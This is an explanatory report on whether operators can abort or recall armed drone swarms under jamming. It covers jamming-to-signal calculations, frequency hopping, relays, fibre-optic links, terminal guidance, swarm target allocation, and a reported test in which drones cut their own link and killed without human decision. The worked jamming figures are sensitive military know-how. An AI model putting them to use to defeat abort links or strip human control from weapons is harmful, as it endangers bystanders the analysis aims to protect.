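# Abort, recall and human intervention in armed drone swarms under jamming and lost communications

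## What it takes to call off a drone attack

An armed drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board that either carries weapons or is itself the weapon. Armed forces use them because an operator at a safe distance can study a target through the drone's camera and choose when to strike. The operator can also change their mind after launch. A bus may pull up beside the target, or the soldiers being targeted may raise their hands in surrender, and the law of war may then require the attacker to cancel. To stop the attack, a radio message must reach a small aircraft that is by then close to an enemy with good reason to block it, and when several drones attack together, the message must stop all of them.

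### Abort, recall, override, deactivation

To abort an attack is to stop it after it has begun but before the weapon takes effect. To recall a drone is to order it to end its mission and return or go to a safe place. An operator can abort an attack without recalling the drone, which then goes on looking for another target. Manufacturers call this a wave-off. In ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), the American manufacturer says that operators of its Switchblade 600 can abort "at any time" if they see non-combatants near the target, then attack the same target or a different one later.

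Override is a broader term, which covers a human replacing any choice the drone's software has made, whether the route, the target or the attack itself. Deactivation means switching off a system or one of its functions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the United States, requires that the military be able to "disengage or deactivate" AI-equipped systems that show unintended behaviour. Deactivating a drone in flight can have a very different result from disengaging it, because if the motor stops, the drone and its warhead fall on whatever is below.

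All of these actions count as live intervention when a human takes them after launch in response to what is then known. Some aborts, however, are automatic. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that seeks out and attacks radars. If the radar it is diving on shuts down, the Harpy can break off and go back to circling without anyone on the attacking side deciding that it should.

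### What is left in the air afterwards

The value of an abort depends largely on the aircraft. An MQ-9 Reaper is a reusable drone that fires missiles and flies home. If its operator aborts before firing, the attack ends and the aircraft lands with its missiles still attached. After firing, the operator has to stop the missile itself, which is much harder.

A loitering munition waits over an area and attacks by crashing its own warhead into a target, so after a wave-off the warhead is still in the air and the battery is still draining. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600 Block 2* gives the current model an endurance of a little over 50 minutes. Within that time the operator has to find another target or an empty place to bring it down, because many loitering munitions cannot land safely. But Bode and Watts note that operators can recover some models that have not detonated. In Shephard Media's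 *SOF Week 2025* (2025), an official of Teledyne FLIR, which makes a munition named Rogue 1, says that its mechanical fuze lets the operator disarm it during or after flight, and that a visual indicator then shows soldiers when they can approach. This is a manufacturer's claim about its own product, but it suggests that buyers could demand safe return.

The simplest one-way attack drones fly a programmed route to coordinates chosen before launch and explode there. If such a drone carries no receiver for orders, its point of no return (the moment after which no order can prevent the weapon from taking effect) is launch. Versions with a radio link and a camera give the operator some of the same options as a loitering munition.

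### When many drones become a swarm

In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) defines a swarm as a group of drones that exchange information and divide the work among themselves. She suggests calling mass attacks without this coordination "proto-swarms". Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) make the same distinction in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute. They argue that the human has to direct the swarm as a whole, because steering each drone individually is both impossible and counterproductive.

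Sellers use the word "swarm" more loosely. Many of the "swarms" on offer in 2023 were remotely controlled or pre-programmed, according to research that Bode and Watts cite. But controlling many drones at once strains the operator even without true swarming. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that one person can control ten of its Warmate munitions at once in a coordinated attack. Somebody watching ten video feeds will probably take longer to spot a child beside one of the targets than somebody watching one, and may have to stop one drone while letting nine continue.

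### Where jamming breaks the chain

Jamming means drowning a radio or satellite-navigation signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Whether it works depends mainly on how strong the noise is relative to the wanted signal at the receiver. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, such as a forged command or a counterfeit satellite signal that shifts the drone's calculated position by several kilometres. Lost link means that a drone no longer receives usable commands from its operator. Jamming, a hill, a broken antenna or distance can cause it. The drone then follows its settings, which may tell it to circle, fly home or carry on.

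A drone can also lose satellite navigation while its command link works. The operator can still order it to stop, but the drone will have trouble finding its way somewhere safe.

A successful abort needs seven things to happen in order, and jamming does not affect them equally.

| Step | What it needs | What jamming does to it |
|---|---|---|
| A human learns that something has changed | Video from the drone, or a report from another observer | Can cut off the video; a separate observer may still get through |
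| The human decides to stop | Time, authority and a clear enough picture | Broken or frozen video slows the decision |
| The human sends the order | A working control station | Usually nothing, so the operator may not know that the order went nowhere |
| The drone receives the order | A command signal that its receiver can pick out of the noise | Blocks it |
| The drone authenticates the order | A complete message that passes a check against forgery | Damaged messages fail the check |
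| The drone obeys | Software that still accepts an abort at this stage of the attack | Nothing directly |
| The drone gets clear | Time to turn, enough battery, a safe place to go and a way of finding it | Loss of satellite navigation can make the safe place hard to find |

Abort orders need authentication, because otherwise an enemy could broadcast a forged one and send every attacking drone away. But a drone that authenticates orders will also reject a real one that arrives garbled.

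The video coming down from the drone, covered in the first row of the table, matters as much as the command going up, though discussions of jamming tend to concentrate on the command. In Warrior Maven's *Tank Destroying Switchblade Drone Now More Lethal Multi Domain*, a company official calls the Switchblade's video link critical, both for the operator's live view of the battlefield and for targeting. The operator identifies the target on the screen, and the munition then steers itself by the pixels that make up the target. The official says that with video and an operator who knows the terrain, the munition can operate without satellite navigation. An operator who loses the video may not see a reason to abort, even if the abort command still works.

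Losing the data link does not necessarily end a drone attack. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could still pursue a target their operator had already selected after the link failed, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. If jamming cut the link at that stage, the attack would continue and the operator could no longer call it off.

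### Thirty seconds

Suppose a drone commits to a target 1,200 metres away, meaning that it leaves its waiting pattern and starts its final run. The operator can still call it off, but at 40 metres per second it will reach the target in 30 seconds. That speed is realistic because it falls between the loiter and sprint speeds AeroVironment lists for the Switchblade 600 Block 2, which are 113 and 185 kilometres per hour (about 31 and 51 metres per second). The human and technical delays below are illustrative round numbers, not measurements.

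At the moment of commitment, a family walks out of the building next to the target. The operator takes 6 seconds to notice and 8 to decide. Sending, receiving and checking the abort order takes another 2 seconds. The drone then needs 4 seconds to turn far enough away that nobody near the target is in danger.

| Seconds since commitment | Metres to target | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | The drone commits; the family appears |
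| 6 | 960 | The operator notices |
| 14 | 640 | The operator decides to abort |
| 16 | 560 | The drone has received and authenticated the order |
| 26 | 160 | **Point of no return** |
| 30 | 0 | Impact |

The order takes effect with 10 seconds to spare, and the family lives. But the margin depends on when they came out. It takes 16 seconds to get from their appearance to an authenticated order, and the order has to be in force by second 26, so they have to appear by second 10, when the drone is 800 metres away. For the remaining two thirds of the run, a change at the target comes too late for this operator to act on, although the radio works perfectly and the drone will accept an abort until second 26. The maker's claim that an attack can be waved off "at any time" is therefore true, at best, only of when the operator can press the button.

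At the Switchblade's sprint speed, the same 1,200 metres takes a little over 23 seconds, which leaves about 3 spare seconds instead of 10.

A jammer near the target that blocks commands once the drone comes within 600 metres moves the point of no return from 160 metres to 600. The drone crosses that line at second 15, but even if someone appears just as the drone commits, the operator's order is not ready until second 16. This operator therefore cannot save anyone who appears during the final run. A faster operator could, as could one who had committed the drone from farther away. If the jammer also blocks video from 600 metres inward, the operator loses the picture at second 15, and one who needs 6 seconds to notice a change will miss anyone who walks out after second 9.

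### In the loop and on the loop

A weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person approves that attack. A weapon with a human on the loop can attack on its own, but a person can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories of "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, respectively. A human is out of the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Just Security gives the example of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that can reportedly find, choose and strike a target with no operator involved.

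Sources draw the boundaries between these categories differently. In the scale that Bode and Watts adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a person who approves targets proposed by the machine is only *on* the loop, whereas Just Security counts that person as *in* it. One aircraft can also fit both descriptions. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. The Pentagon's categories may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

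Whether an attack can be called off depends on what the weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. A weapon that is still waiting for approval will not attack, whereas one that needs only the absence of a veto will go ahead, so an enemy can disable the veto by jamming the link. Keeping a human in the loop, with each attack requiring approval, is therefore safer until the operator approves the attack. After that the difference largely disappears, because only a message that reaches the drone can stop it.

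Manufacturers say that most loitering munitions on the market let the operator approve a strike and call it off afterwards. Bode and Watts, who surveyed 24 models, caution that public information does not show how much control operators exercise in combat. Having a human "in the loop" also does not guarantee that the attack can be stopped. The Department of Defense directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before damage becomes unacceptable. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon contains no such condition and includes "fire and forget" missiles, which need nothing more from the operator after launch. A human is in the loop for these missiles because a human chose the target, even though there may be no way to call the missile off.

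## How jamming cuts the operator's link

A drone in a swarm can depend on four links. One carries the operator's commands to the drone, another sends video and status reports back, a third carries messages between drones, and a fourth brings in satellite-navigation signals. Jamming acts on receivers, and these links have receivers in different places and usually on different frequencies, so an enemy can cut one link and leave the others working.

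### What the operator loses with each link

Without the command link, the operator cannot abort. If the video link still works, they can watch the attack but not stop it. JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, an article for electronic-warfare officers, ranks this one-way state as the jammer's second-best result, after blocking communication in both directions.

If jamming cuts only the video feed, the operator's abort command can still reach the drones, but the operator may not see a reason to send it. A commander could require operators to abort whenever they lose video, but they would then abandon many attacks on legitimate targets.

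If the drones cannot communicate with each other, an operator with a separate command link to every drone can still stop them all. But if the swarm passes orders from drone to drone, a stop order may reach only some of them.

Losing satellite navigation mainly threatens a recall, because blocked or falsified signals can leave a drone flying on wrong coordinates or out of control (Aghayev, Rustamov and colleagues, 2025). Many of the cheapest attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot flies through video goggles, and have no satellite receiver to jam. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes pilots navigating by the camera, their knowledge of the terrain and a navigator's spoken directions.

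### Why control is weakest near the target

A Ukrainian officer interviewed by Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, compares a drone's radio signal to a song playing from a speaker. The crudest way to stop anyone following the song is to bring a bigger speaker. How big it has to be depends on how far the listener is from each speaker, and for the command link the listener is the drone. In free space, the ratio of jamming to signal at the drone's receiver is:

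**J/S = (jammer power / operator power) × (distance to operator / distance to jammer)²**

Distance is squared because radio energy spreads over a sphere, so at twice the distance a receiver picks up a quarter of the power. Engineers usually give the ratio of the two signals in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, and at 0 dB the signals are equally strong.

The formula assumes that the drone has a clear line of sight to both transmitters, with no reflections from the ground. It also assumes that all the antennas work equally well in every direction, and that the jammer puts all its power into the channel the drone is using.

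Suppose a 10-watt jammer is 11 kilometres from an operator with a 1-watt transmitter, and a drone flies straight from the operator towards the jammer. When the drone is 1 kilometre from the operator and 10 from the jammer, the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) is 10 × (1/10)² = 0.1, or −10 dB, so the operator's signal is ten times as strong as the jammer's. When the drone is 10 kilometres from the operator and 1 from the jammer, J/S is 10 × (10/1)² = 1,000, or +30 dB. The two signals are equally strong only 2.6 kilometres into the flight.

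A jammer protecting a target is usually near it, so the operator's control is weakest where an abort matters most. Increasing the operator's transmitter power is a poor remedy, because matching the jammer at the far end of this flight would take a 1,000-watt transmitter, which would be heavy and easy for the enemy to locate.

The jammer's advantage grows near the ground. JED uses a model that includes the signal's reflection off the earth, in which power falls with the fourth power of distance instead of the square. If the operator's and jammer's antennas are equally high, J/S at the far end rises from 1,000 to 100,000 (50 dB). Hills and buildings can also block the operator's signal without any jamming. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served on a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025, writes that drones often lost their connection as they descended towards a target up to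 10 kilometres from the pilot. Pilots sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and let inertia carry it in. The pilot can no longer abort such an attack once the signal fades.

The video receiver is with the operator, 11 kilometres from the jammer in the same example. If the drone sends video at 1 watt from 10 kilometres away, J/S at the receiver is about 8 (+9 dB). Distance alone would therefore make commands fail well before video. Yet Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, reports that jamming of control links has not disabled Ukraine's small-drone fleet, and calls video the acute weakness on both sides. Video is probably more vulnerable because it has to carry more data, which limits how well engineers can protect the link.

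### How many drones jamming stops

Jajcay kept statistics on his team's flights. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of them, and about 3% more failed because Ukrainian forces had switched on their own jammers without warning the team. Interference from other drones ended at least another 3%. 43% of the flights hit their target. These figures describe one team with cheap analogue radios, whose commanders sometimes insisted on flying into almost certain jamming. They also leave out missions that the team declined because of interference, so they could overstate or understate the effect of jamming.

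Units that operate jammers report higher success. In *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps claims to suppress "up to 95%" of enemy drones. It published the claim on the professional holiday of Ukraine's electronic-warfare specialists, and "up to" presumably means its best result. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot* reports a regiment's count from 2026, in which 646 of the drones were FPVs. The count gives no success rate without the number of drones that got through.

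All these figures are for lost drones, not failed aborts, and the two numbers can be very different. An FPV drone that depends entirely on its pilot usually crashes when jamming cuts the link, so the attack ends even though the pilot can no longer call it off. Losing the ability to abort becomes dangerous when the drone can continue alone, for example with terminal guidance, an onboard system that steers it onto the target in the last part of the flight.

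### Spreading the signal

In frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver switch channels together in a sequence the enemy does not know. A jammer that cannot predict the next channel has to spread its power across all of them. Counter UAV Hub's *Jammer Effectiveness Calculator* accounts for this in the J/S formula by multiplying the jammer's power by the width of the drone's channel and dividing by the width of the jammed band. Another form of spread spectrum mixes each bit of the message with a long code and sends the result across a wide band. A receiver with the code can add the pieces back together, while most of the jammer's noise stays spread out.

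Engineers call this advantage processing gain. Hopping over 1,000 channels gives up to 30 dB, just enough to cancel the +30 dB in the example and make the two signals equal. The table shows how close to the jammer the drone can fly before the signals become equal.

| Processing gain | Distance from jammer at which the signals are equal |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 km |
| 20 dB | 2.6 km |
| 30 dB | 1.0 km |
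| 40 dB | 0.34 km |

Real receivers often need the wanted signal to be somewhat stronger than the noise, so these distances are optimistic, but they show how much gain an abort requires. The drone in the earlier example commits to its target from 1,200 metres at 40 metres per second, and its operator needs 16 seconds to get an abort order to it. If the jammer is beside the target, a link with 30 dB of gain fails 5 seconds into the final run, too early for the operator to abort in response to anything seen during that run. With 40 dB, the link lasts almost 22 seconds, so the operator can save a person who appears in the first 5 seconds or so, compared with the first 10 without jamming.

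Frequency hopping fails against a reactive jammer that can keep up, because the jammer detects the signal and immediately transmits on the same channel, again concentrating its power on the channel in use. Drone makers have responded by moving to new frequencies. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre with 38 interviewees, finds that FPV drones mainly used two bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they operated anywhere from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side had enough jammers to cover the whole range along the front.

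Spreading a signal over more spectrum protects video much less than it protects commands. Spreading a command link of 10 kilobits per second a thousandfold takes roughly 10 megahertz of spectrum. Doing the same for video at 5 megabits per second would take about 5 gigahertz, far more than a small drone's radio can use. An abort order is only a few bits long, so engineers can make it much more resistant to jamming than the video an operator would rely on when deciding to send it.

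Directional antennas concentrate transmission or reception in one direction. An operator's antenna with 10 dB of gain has the same effect as ten times the power. An antenna on the drone can favour signals from behind, where the operator is, over those from a jammer ahead. This advantage disappears if the drone flies past the jammer or turns without re-aiming the antenna. The jammer's crew can also use a directional antenna.

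### Going around the jammer

A relay drone receives the operator's signal and retransmits it from closer to the attacking drone. Its height helps the signal clear hills, and the shorter final hop lowers J/S at the attacking drone. But the enemy can also jam the relay's receiver. In the example, a 1-watt relay placed 1 kilometre behind the attacking drone cuts J/S at that drone from +30 to +10 dB. The relay itself, 9 kilometres from the operator and 2 from the jammer, has a J/S of +23 dB. Even with the relay at the best point along the route, J/S on the weaker hop is about +17 dB. A single relay therefore helps most against terrain, and against a strong jammer it also needs spreading, better antennas or more relays.

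In a mesh network every drone can act as a relay, so messages may still get through when one drone is jammed or destroyed. Each relay adds some delay, and a mesh with too few drones within range of each other splits into groups that can't communicate with each other. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reports that Russia has used mesh networks for long-range drone communications since late 2025. Some drones also carry Ukrainian SIM cards, according to Molloy, so that their operators can steer them over commercial mobile networks.

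Satellite links carry commands and video far beyond the horizon without a chain of relays on the ground or in the air. However, satellite signals weaken over the long distance, which makes them easier to jam, according to a note from the Hoover Institution. The company that owns the satellites can also cut off the user. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked its Starlink service for Russian users in Ukraine, and the Institute for the Study of War found that this was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range. Ukraine also depends on Starlink, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) describes outages as a threat to the country's progress in shooting down jet-powered drones.

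### Control through a cable

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre about as thin as a hair, which unwinds behind it in flight. The fibre transmits the pilot's commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. Because this link doesn't use radio, a jammer can't block it, and the pilot keeps a clear picture down to ground level and inside buildings and tunnels. To stop the drone, the enemy has to shoot it down, catch it in a net or cut the fibre.

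Molloy puts the typical range of fibre-optic drones in January 2026 at 15 to 25 kilometres, with later reports of 40 to 50 and a Russian effort to reach 65. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports 100-kilometre reels on sale in Russia, but this does not show that a drone can carry one that far with a useful warhead. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that a spool can weigh more than a kilogram, and describes faulty winding and entire batches that units could not use.

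Cable makes an abort more reliable but a recall harder. The pilot can order the drone to swerve away from a target at any point while the fibre holds, but Jajcay writes that these drones cannot really double back or circle without risking a tangle. If the cable snaps, commands and video are lost together. It is less clear how often this happens. Braszko (2025) says in *Fiber Optic Drones*, a US Army lessons-learned paper, that fast-flying drones can lay cable even through forests without snagging. However, one of Molloy's interviewees saw Russian drones in the Kursk region slow down so much among trees that soldiers could shoot them with shotguns.

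### Does jamming leave no choice but autonomy?

People who favour more autonomous weapons often argue that jamming makes them unavoidable, since a drone that loses contact with its operator must work without one. The spread of fibre-optic drones, which are controlled through a cable that radio jamming does not affect, is strong evidence against this as a general claim. In January 2026 a Ukrainian official told Ukrainska Pravda that they made up no more than 15% of all drones along the front, but a former defence minister put deliveries since July 2025 at 352,000. Ukraine delivered 92% of its 2025 total in less than four months of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*. By September, fibre-optic models accounted for 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, as Vivdych (2026) reports in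 *20% to 70%*. The National Guard is only one branch of the forces, so the share along the whole front may not have risen as steeply. In Russia, a manufacturer's director claimed national output of more than 50,000 a month, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025).

The Atlantic Council credits Russian fibre-optic drones with helping to make Ukraine's position in Kursk unsustainable before its withdrawal in March 2025. Pilots could steer them to targets in places where radio-controlled drones failed.

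The argument for autonomy is stronger for drones that cannot use a fibre-optic cable. A long-range strike drone flies hundreds of kilometres, too far for a cable, and a loitering munition normally waits by circling, the flight pattern least suited to a trailing fibre. A cable drone can land beside a road and wait there, but it sees much less than a drone circling overhead.

Fibre-optic control is also hard to use with swarms. Drones that cross paths or fly close together can catch each other's cables, so the tight, changing formations that make a swarm useful are also the most likely to break its link to the operator. Each drone needs its own spool and its own connection at the launch site, where a bundle of glinting fibres can reveal the operators' position. The drones can exchange messages by cable only if the messages travel down one fibre to the ground and up another. Cable does let many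 drones work in the same area without radio interference, whereas Jajcay's team sometimes waited half an hour for a free frequency. But this helps individually piloted drones more than a swarm under one operator.

A compromise would be to run a fibre-optic cable to one lead drone, which would pass orders to the others by short-range radio or light. The Hoover note proposes a similar arrangement without the cable, in which a controller drone directs cheaper ones through simple optical receivers. Short links are harder to jam. If the lead drone transmits at 1 watt from 100 metres away, a follower 1 kilometre from the 10-watt jammer has a J/S ratio of −10 dB, the same as a drone 1 kilometre from its operator had at the start of the flight. But if the cable broke, the operator could no longer send an abort order to any drone in the group.

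## Why designers move decisions onto the drone

Long-range drones, loitering munitions and swarms are hard to control by cable, so designers have given the aircraft some of the work that operators used to do by radio. Jamming is only one of their reasons. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, also lists hills that block the signal, the difficulty of flying an FPV drone by hand, and delays of two to three seconds on the link. A truck driving at 64 kilometres per hour covers 36 to 53 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards where it used to be. A representative of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics, quoted in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), says onboard functions also let one operator control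 more drones at once.

### The control that manufacturers advertise

Bode and Watts's 2023 catalogue of 24 loitering munitions provides a baseline. At least 16 states had acquired these munitions, and manufacturers advertised most of them with the approval and abort functions described earlier and a two-way data link for monitoring the munition. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two models, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2.

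The catalogue rests on public material. A brochure can show that a munition has an abort function, but not how well the army trained its operators, how long they have to use the function, or how often the link survives. Bode and Watts therefore ask states to publish more. They judge that automation already appears to have weakened operators' control over individual targeting decisions, and may have made it "more nominal than meaningful". The study gives good reason not to treat an advertised abort function as evidence that operators can stop attacks in combat, though it doesn't show that these functions fail.

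### Navigation without satellites

Navigation is the first function to move on board. According to CSIS, a Ukrainian long-range strike drone has to cross a belt of Russian electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide, often on a route of more than 1,000 waypoints. Its computer works out the drone's position by matching camera images to stored satellite images and terrain data. Other drones use visual odometry, which estimates movement from how ground features shift between successive camera images. Ukraine's defence ministry says its medium-range strike drones now also navigate without reliable satellite signals, as Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) reports.

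Letting a drone navigate on its own takes away almost none of the operator's ability to stop an attack. As long as a command link exists, the operator can call the drone off at any point before its final run, and recall becomes easier because the drone can find its way home. The Ukrainian company ZIR System flew a drone for three miles without satellite navigation and returned it to its starting point. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has struck Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route alone, but an operator still steers most of the final approach by hand. One operator described doing this at a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials declined to tell CSIS how the link works at that range.

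VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, has a cruder aid, a cruise-control mode that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed area. CSIS puts the radius of Russia's portable jammers at 200 to 300 metres, so a drone flying at 40 metres per second crosses the full width in 10 to 15 seconds. Nobody can abort during that time, but the drone does not yet have a target.

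Onboard navigation also lets designers leave out the radio altogether, which moves the point of no return back to launch.

### Terminal guidance

With terminal guidance, a human still chooses the target. CSIS watched a demonstration of a module made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. The pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the video feed and flipped a switch. The software then marked the truck with a red square and took over. One algorithm followed the truck, another handled the flight controls, and a neural network kept correcting the target's outline. The module costs about $50 to $100 and fits the most common FPV drones.

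Whether a human can still stop an attack depends on how far from the target the drone locks on. RBC-Ukraine, citing a November 2025 report in *Le Monde*, says the company's TFL-1 module guides the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres. CSIS found that recognition ranges had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The table applies the earlier example to these distances. In that example, the drone flies at 40 metres per second, the operator needs 16 seconds to get an abort order to it, and the drone takes 4 seconds to turn clear.

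| Distance at lock-on | Time to impact | When a bystander must appear for an abort to save them, if the link holds |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 12.5 s | Before lock-on |
| 1,000 m | 25 s | Within 5 s of lock-on |
| 2,000 m | 50 s | Within 30 s of lock-on |

If the link fails at lock-on, nobody can call off the attack to spare a bystander who appears afterwards. At 500 metres this makes no difference for this operator, whose order would have come too late anyway, but a quicker pilot watching a single screen would lose a few useful seconds. At 2 kilometres it removes half a minute in which a human could have intervened. Better recognition software therefore makes the problem worse. It lets the drone lock on from farther away, outside the jammer's reach, so the human's last look at the target is older when the warhead goes off.

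Even if the link still works after lock-on, the pilot may not be able to abort. CSIS writes that a VGI-9 pilot who still has contact can make small corrections to the aim, for example towards a tank's thinner armour. Cancelling the attack is a separate function that the software also has to support.

Ukrainian accounts leave little doubt that drones finish attacks after losing their operator. Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot with the call sign Mex on a 20-kilometre strike against what looked like a Russian tank. He says his team "simply could not hit it" without the guidance system, which keeps steering the drone at the image of the target when contact breaks. In a Business Insider interview relayed by 24 Канал, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former operator, gives a similar account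 of the Hornet, an American-made strike drone. Operators control the Hornet through Starlink, and it can lose the signal in a steep dive or a sharp turn, even without jamming. In June 2025, when Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian airbases, some lost their signal and carried on to their assigned targets by themselves.

On some interceptor drones, which attack other drones in the air, losing the link starts the attack. Lange (2026) describes software that locks on once it has identified a hostile drone with enough confidence. The pilot can then trigger the final run, but if jamming breaks the connection, the software triggers it automatically. The danger to bystanders is smaller when the target is an unmanned aircraft. In a drone that attacks vehicles or people, the same rule would let an enemy jammer remove the human's last chance to stop the attack.

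### How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate

An unnamed Ukrainian official said in 2024 that manually flown drones hit their targets 30–50% of the time and predicted 80% for drones with computer vision, according to Nover in GZERO Media. CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation, including on the final approach, had raised the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%.

The size of that improvement depends on the pilot. CSIS also gives highly skilled operators a success rate of 30 to 50%, and Jajcay's team recorded 43%. For pilots like these, a rate of 70 to 80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high, which is less than the three to four times in the study's summary. The definition of a hit is also loose. Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", and a strike that close will probably damage a tank but may miss its weak points.

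Soldiers' reports are mixed. RBC-Ukraine reports that all of the first ten launches in the TFL-1 trials hit. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A system with a true hit rate of 80% would hit ten times in a row in about one of every nine attempts. The commander of a National Guard drone unit told Forbes that his tests were "quite inconclusive" because the target had to stand out clearly from its background. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* reports that he also disputes the developers' claim that an 80% hit rate beats human pilots. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* mentions misses in which the Hornet's automatic lock failed to allow for small obstacles.

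The 2026 evidence is mostly about scale. DroneXL (2026) reports that Ukrainian factories make tens of thousands of drones a month with The Fourth Law's modules. In July the armed forces could order the Kolibri 10 Advance, a new model that reaches about 40 kilometres and flies its attack run without a pilot. According to Trench Art, AI targeting came into large-scale use on FPV drones in 2025 and on medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Buyers evidently believe the modules work well enough to pay for.

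None of these figures measures how often an attack should have stopped. A drone that hits a truck after a child has climbed into it counts as a success. If a pilot would have called off one attack in a hundred during the final seconds, no hit rate would show the loss of those aborts.

### Dividing targets within a swarm

The next function to move on board is deciding which drone does what. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in the late 2010s in a programme called CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment). According to a summary by OODA Loop, its drones shared information and divided up objectives through short bursts of communication under jamming. *Восстание машин откладывается, но роботы поумнели* (Antipov, 2026) describes a newer test by the American companies L3Harris and Shield AI, in which one drone detected an unknown radio signal and software sent the others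 around it without waiting for a command from the ground. Changing the route leaves the choice of target with the human, but an operator who wants to stop the drones may find them somewhere unexpected.

The best-known system in combat is made by Swarmer, whose software Ukrainian units use. The drones work out the order of attack among themselves and adjust when a battery runs low, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025). According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a typical group has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The operator sets a zone, marks targets in the reconnaissance video, orders the strikes and can abort the mission. The software then chooses which bomber attacks and when, based on distance, battery and remaining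 bombs. Unless the operator aborts, the bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target is destroyed.

The operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, which makes the link harder for the enemy to disrupt but also slows an abort, unless an emergency order can be sent outside the schedule. Suppose a family appears just as a drone starts the 30-second final run from the earlier example. By second 14, the operator has decided to abort, and the order has to start transmitting by second 24. With one transmission slot every 60 seconds, the chance that it falls in those 10 seconds is one in six. A late order can be more useful with Swarmer's bombers than with a drone that crashes into its target. Each bomber may carry up to 25 small bombs, so an order that comes too late to stop the first can still stop the rest.

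Reallocation also means that the operator has to withdraw a target from the whole group to stop an attack. If one bomber obeys an abort and the software passes its target to the other, the attack continues.

It is hard to tell how much of this coordination happens in practice. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, write in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but a supported mission need not involve a coordinated swarm. In 2025 CSIS found swarming still at the stage of small experiments. Fink and Westlake also concede that if the intelligence behind a mission is poor, operators may have little chance to correct the problem once contact with the drones starts to break down.

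### Searching for and choosing targets

When a drone searches an area and picks its own target, sending it there is the last decision a human is sure to make. A supervisor may still veto the attack while the link works, but if the link fails, the supervisor cannot veto it or learn which target the drone has chosen.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a drone does this, and accounts of the Hornet differ. UNITED24 Media, relaying the German newspaper BILD, reports that the software highlights and ranks possible targets and that an operator approves one before the strike. Zhluktenko also says a human makes the final choice. But George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says, in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, that the drone can select a target independently, even without a connection to its pilot. He adds that the precise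 role of AI remains unclear. All three could be right if the software can choose a target but Ukrainian units normally require approval. The difference matters under jamming because only a Hornet that can choose alone would still attack if the link failed before an operator had approved a target.

A more extreme case became public on 10 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), published that August, describes a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI, and attacked with no human involved in the final decision. Once they cut the link, no one could have stopped them by radio. According to an earlier article in the same journal, the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers.

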